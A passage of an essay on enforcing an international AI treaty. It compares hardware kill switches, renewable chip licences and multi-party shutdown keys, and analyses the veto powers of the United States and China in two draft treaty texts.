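|---|---|---|
| Council order with no end date | Chips stay off | Those who want them off |
| Council order with an end date | Chips come back on | Those who want them on |
| Snapback after a technical finding | Chips go off | Those who want them off |
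| Licence that every key holder must renew | Chips go off | Those who want them off |
| Shutdown command that every key holder must approve | Chips stay on | Those who want them on |

In their notes on withdrawal from the treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install permanent kill switches in each other's large clusters, or that several parties could jointly control the licence locks on new chips. Without special hardware, the parties could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the treaty. The paper's treaty text instead requires a withdrawing state to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, to surrender its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A state leaving in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply.

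Unlike a Council resolution, a key works even if the accused government rejects the decision, provided that the hardware is secure. But a permanent switch would let one president destroy the other country's AI industry during a trade dispute, and fear of this might tempt each side to act first. A renewable licence that lapses after a few days is safer. A rule that, for example, three of five holders must agree before the chips stop would be safer still. No single government could then force a shutdown or prevent one, and the parties could include countries that trust neither the United States nor China.

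*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that would block the training of any model above a set limit unless it had passed safety checks, so nobody would need to vote on each breach. A state that makes its own chips could still escape the restriction by producing chips without it, but this would take time, during which others could react.

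*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that operating licences would probably have to be built into chips during manufacture, and that designing them to resist a determined adversary may be difficult. For existing chips, it suggests the cruder method of unplugging the data centre, or only certain servers, while others check the power draw or watch by camera. This requires the host's cooperation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions which institution would control an international "Off Switch", when it should use it, and how to secure it against hackers or a misaligned AI. Governments are also wary of shutdown switches under foreign control. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips have kill switches.

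### The veto inside the MIRI draft

An AI treaty could avoid the Security Council by giving these decisions to its own governing body. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues does this in part, but it still gives the United States and China a veto each. The two countries decide by consensus on its Executive Council, and each can also veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the inspections.

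This arrangement is strict about permission to train. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on the site, so either country can block it. The same rule also shields a veto holder from enforcement if it breaks the treaty. Article VII requires a state to power off its AI hardware if the technical body decides it cannot verify how the state is using the hardware. The article also lists remote deactivation by the Executive Council among the methods the technical body may adopt. Both provisions closely resemble the snapback clause above. But if the hardware were Chinese, China could veto the technical body's decision and withhold its consent to remote deactivation. It could also block a challenge inspection of its own site or a finding that it had broken the treaty, since the draft doesn't exclude the accused member from the decision.

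The paper defends the small council by arguing that any agreement needs the United States and China, and that fewer members can decide faster. That argument is persuasive for a treaty aimed mainly at third countries, which have no vote. But if the United States or China cheats, the other can rely only on Article XII and its claim to self-defence. Reviewing a strike under that article also requires consensus, so the United States could block a finding that its own attack was excessive.

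By contrast, the treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website gives no member of its Executive Council a veto. The council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for members elected by region. It decides almost everything by majority, including challenge inspections, so eight votes would be enough to send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre. This removes the veto problem on paper, much as Baruch proposed to, but the United States and China would first have to ratify a treaty that lets the other thirteen members outvote them both.
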